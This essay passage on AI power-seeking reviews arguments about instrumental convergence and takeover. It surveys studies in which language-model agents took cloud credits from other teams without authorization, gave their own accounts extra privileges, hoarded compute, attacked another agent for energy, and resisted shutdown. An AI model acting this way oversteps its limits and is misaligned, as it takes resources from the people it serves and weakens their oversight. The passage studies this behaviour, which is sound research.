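Even if resources are useful for nearly every goal, an agent may not seek many of them. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe requires the third claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly supported the first.

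His example is robbing a bank. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise find power useful and still reject the harm involved in getting it, though this does not show that AI systems will care about such harm. Thorstad argues that language models understand moral reasons well, and reports that when he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence about what it would do as an agent with a long task and a chance to act.

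The bird in the famine example has no concern for others, but it too stops at a modest reserve, because carrying fat has drawbacks. Drawbacks also matter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that takes over the world to make sure it has made a single paperclip. The machine gains very little from each further check, so the story works only if taking over has almost no drawbacks for it.

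On Tarsney's view, if an agent could gain the power to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, most goals would give it reason to try, unless it was already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. But if AI systems end up in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power, knowing that power is useful may not help much in predicting what they will do. Thorstad and Tarsney therefore disagree less than they seem to. How far an agent goes to gain power depends on what it would have to give up, including anything else it values, such as people's welfare.

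Gaining control can also close off options. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that agents may tend to preserve their options, but that disempowering people could remove some by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Losing those options matters more to an agent that needs people than to one that could do everything they do.

### What language-model agents have done

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents built on language models gather resources without being told to. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer, with ten tasks per run. They looked for actions beyond what a task required, such as hoarding computing resources or giving the model's own account extra privileges. Some runs included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and some included a notice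 that someone would review its work for shortcuts.

A separate language model acted as judge and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, individual models' rates ranged from 0 to 5.56%. Resource acquisition averaged 0.87% before correction. The highest rate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly reflected confusion, because the model often started later tasks before anyone had asked it to. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek more privileges, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates are probably not the result of the judge missing obvious cases. But the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge did not flag.

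This test involved little uncertainty because the models could see the names of all ten tasks from the start, so they had less reason than most workers to prepare for surprises. The termination warning did not clearly increase power-seeking, which the judge flagged in 2% of tasks without either message and 1% with the warning alone. Power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, occurring in 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1% of those that took five or fewer. Perhaps the models tried more things when they were unsure what would work, but they may also have been reacting to obstacles or making mistakes.

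*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without permission. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The paper also changed one feature of the tasks at a time and compared the results with a matching version.

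| Change | Effect on the rate of shortcuts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Approved procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Task described as critical | 0.0 |
| Critical task also described as a matter of survival | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

The models took shortcuts mostly to get past an obstacle, and in nearly nine in ten of the clear cases they had first tried the approved procedure. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took exactly 500 from another team without authorization, which left it no reserve. An agent worried about future shortages might have taken more. GPT-5.5 faced the same problem, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. None of the changes made the tasks more or less predictable, so the experiment cannot show whether uncertainty would make agents take more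 than they need.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a study, published in March 2026, in which Mia Hopman and others looked for self-preservation and resource acquisition in realistic settings. The rates were low but very sensitive to phrases in the instructions that encouraged the model to act independently.

Rates can be much higher when an agent is short of something it needs to survive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two agents in a simulated world were running out of energy, and each could share its energy or attack the other to take more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model. The agents were already short of energy, so the attacks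 show how some models respond to scarcity, not whether they prepare for an uncertain future.

Agents in a few other studies of uncertain situations showed little sign of excessive caution. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent spent 50 rounds assigning work to one of two others, one of which was better. Each round gave some information, so trying both for a while had option value. But the language models settled on one within a few rounds, often the worse one, and rarely reconsidered. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents ran a simulated company under uncertainty and allocated its resources far less effectively than human experts did.

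Some agents gather information before they act. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes five models that had to reach a goal despite noisy information and spreading hazards. They generally used their early moves to scan and measure, then moved toward the goal once they had a partial map. The researchers varied the noise and instability, but for each level they reported win rates, not how much information the agents gathered. They observed the early scanning in runs with every source of uncertainty switched on, so there is no calmer version to compare it with.

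None of these studies varied how predictable a resource was and measured how much of it the agents gathered. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes a related gap in two prominent studies of self-preservation, which tested reactions to acute threats but not resource acquisition or preparation over a long period.

### Calculation or imitation

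If a language model did stockpile resources, the cause might be unrelated to its goals. Language models learn from human writing, which includes accounts of people filling their cellars before a storm and stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. In a similar situation, a model may imitate that behavior. The imitation could still do harm, but whether it occurred would depend on how closely the situation resembled those texts.

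The evidence is mixed on whether models act to survive because they calculate consequences or because they imitate survival stories. Describing the energy shortage as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%, which suggests that the description mattered more than the shortage. But an agent that reasons about consequences might also care less about dying in a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time either way. In Instrumental Choices, dramatic wording made no difference, while making the shortcut useless sharply reduced its use. This fits calculation better than imitation, although human writing also includes many people who don't take useless shortcuts. Misunderstood instructions are another possible explanation, and follow-up work suggests that they account for much of the resistance to shutdown in an earlier experiment.

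Comparing versions of one model from different stages of its training might help show where a tendency to seek resources comes from. If the tendency appears before reinforcement learning, imitation is a likely source. If it appears or grows afterward, reinforcement learning may have contributed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes this comparison with OLMo-3, an openly available model. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.) But its test scores what the models write in response to prompts, which may differ from what they do when they can act.

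The example of the two projects could separate the explanations more directly. An agent would choose between paying a small fee to keep both projects open and committing to one immediately. In some versions, it would learn the state of the world before choosing a project, and in others it would never learn it. The instructions would otherwise be identical, and would always describe the future as uncertain. An agent that calculates whether the fee is worthwhile would pay in the first case and refuse in the second. An agent that had merely learned that prudent people keep their options open would probably pay in both.
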